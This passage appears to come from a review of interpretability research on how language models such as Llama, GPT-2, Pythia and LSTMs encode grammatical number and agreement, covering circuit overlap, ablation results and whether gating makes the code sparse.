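If agreement depends on a small circuit, other grammatical rules might use the same parts. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. For each of 67 English grammatical phenomena, they compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most.

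Subject-verb agreement, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these books"), and agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent ("the girl saw herself") shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another. They shared only 6% to 8% with phenomena outside agreement. Two random selections would share about 1%. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the corresponding phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units.

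The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Even different kinds of agreement share at most a quarter of their units. Units that respond to an unsuitable noun or verb in grammatical sentences also overlap with the agreement units by 13%, not far below 15%. The effect of removing units varied greatly between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

The fixed 1% cut-off also can't show how sparse the code is, because it selects the same share of units, about 770 in GPT-2 XL, however many the model needs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that it could miss a more distributed code. Their units react to a violation after it occurs, whereas units 776 and 988 and the Pythia circuit help to predict the verb before it appears. The modest loss after removing 1% of the units therefore doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues, who chose neurons for their effect on the verb.

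Search methods can also make a circuit look larger than it is. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) found a circuit of 12 attention heads for simple singular subjects and one of 125 heads, out of the model's 144, for a mixture of harder cases. But the circuit for plural subjects reached only 53% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full model, so the search probably failed to find the right parts.

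### Do gates make the code sparse?

In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues guessed that LSTMs store number in few units because each unit has its own gates. Pythia has no such gates but still develops a sparse code for number. Gates are therefore not necessary for sparsity, although they could encourage it in an LSTM.

The history of the Pythia circuit is harder to reconcile with the guess. At step 2,000, the model already got nearly every pair right with a circuit that was far from sparse, and the circuit later shrank without any gain in accuracy. So the difficulty of the task did not force number into a few neurons, and something else in continued training favoured a smaller circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialized one, but they have no explanation for the change. The same process might have produced units 776 and 988.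 The published ablations cover only fully trained LSTMs, so we can't tell whether number was spread over hundreds of units earlier in training.

The guess may still hold in a broader form, in which any operation that acts on each unit separately could lead a network to store a simple feature in single units. LSTM gates act this way, and so do a transformer's neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to its own summed input. The values inside an attention head have no such function, and there grammatical number lies along a direction that need not line up with any single value. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because Yao and colleagues searched for individual neurons in one part of the model and for a direction in the other, and each method could detect only the kind of encoding it was designed for.

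Comparing the finished circuits cannot answer the question either, because an LSTM unit takes part at every word, while the pythia neurons matter at only one position, and the two teams measured damage differently. A more informative test would be to train recurrent networks of the same size on the same text, some with a gate for every unit and others with one gate shared by many units. If the original guess is right, the networks with shared gates should spread number over more units. The artificial-language study could be a starting point, since it trained simple recurrent networks without gates, but it reported unit-by-unit ablations only for an LSTM. State-space models, which also carry a state from word to word, would allow a similar comparison at a larger scale, especially with copies saved during training.
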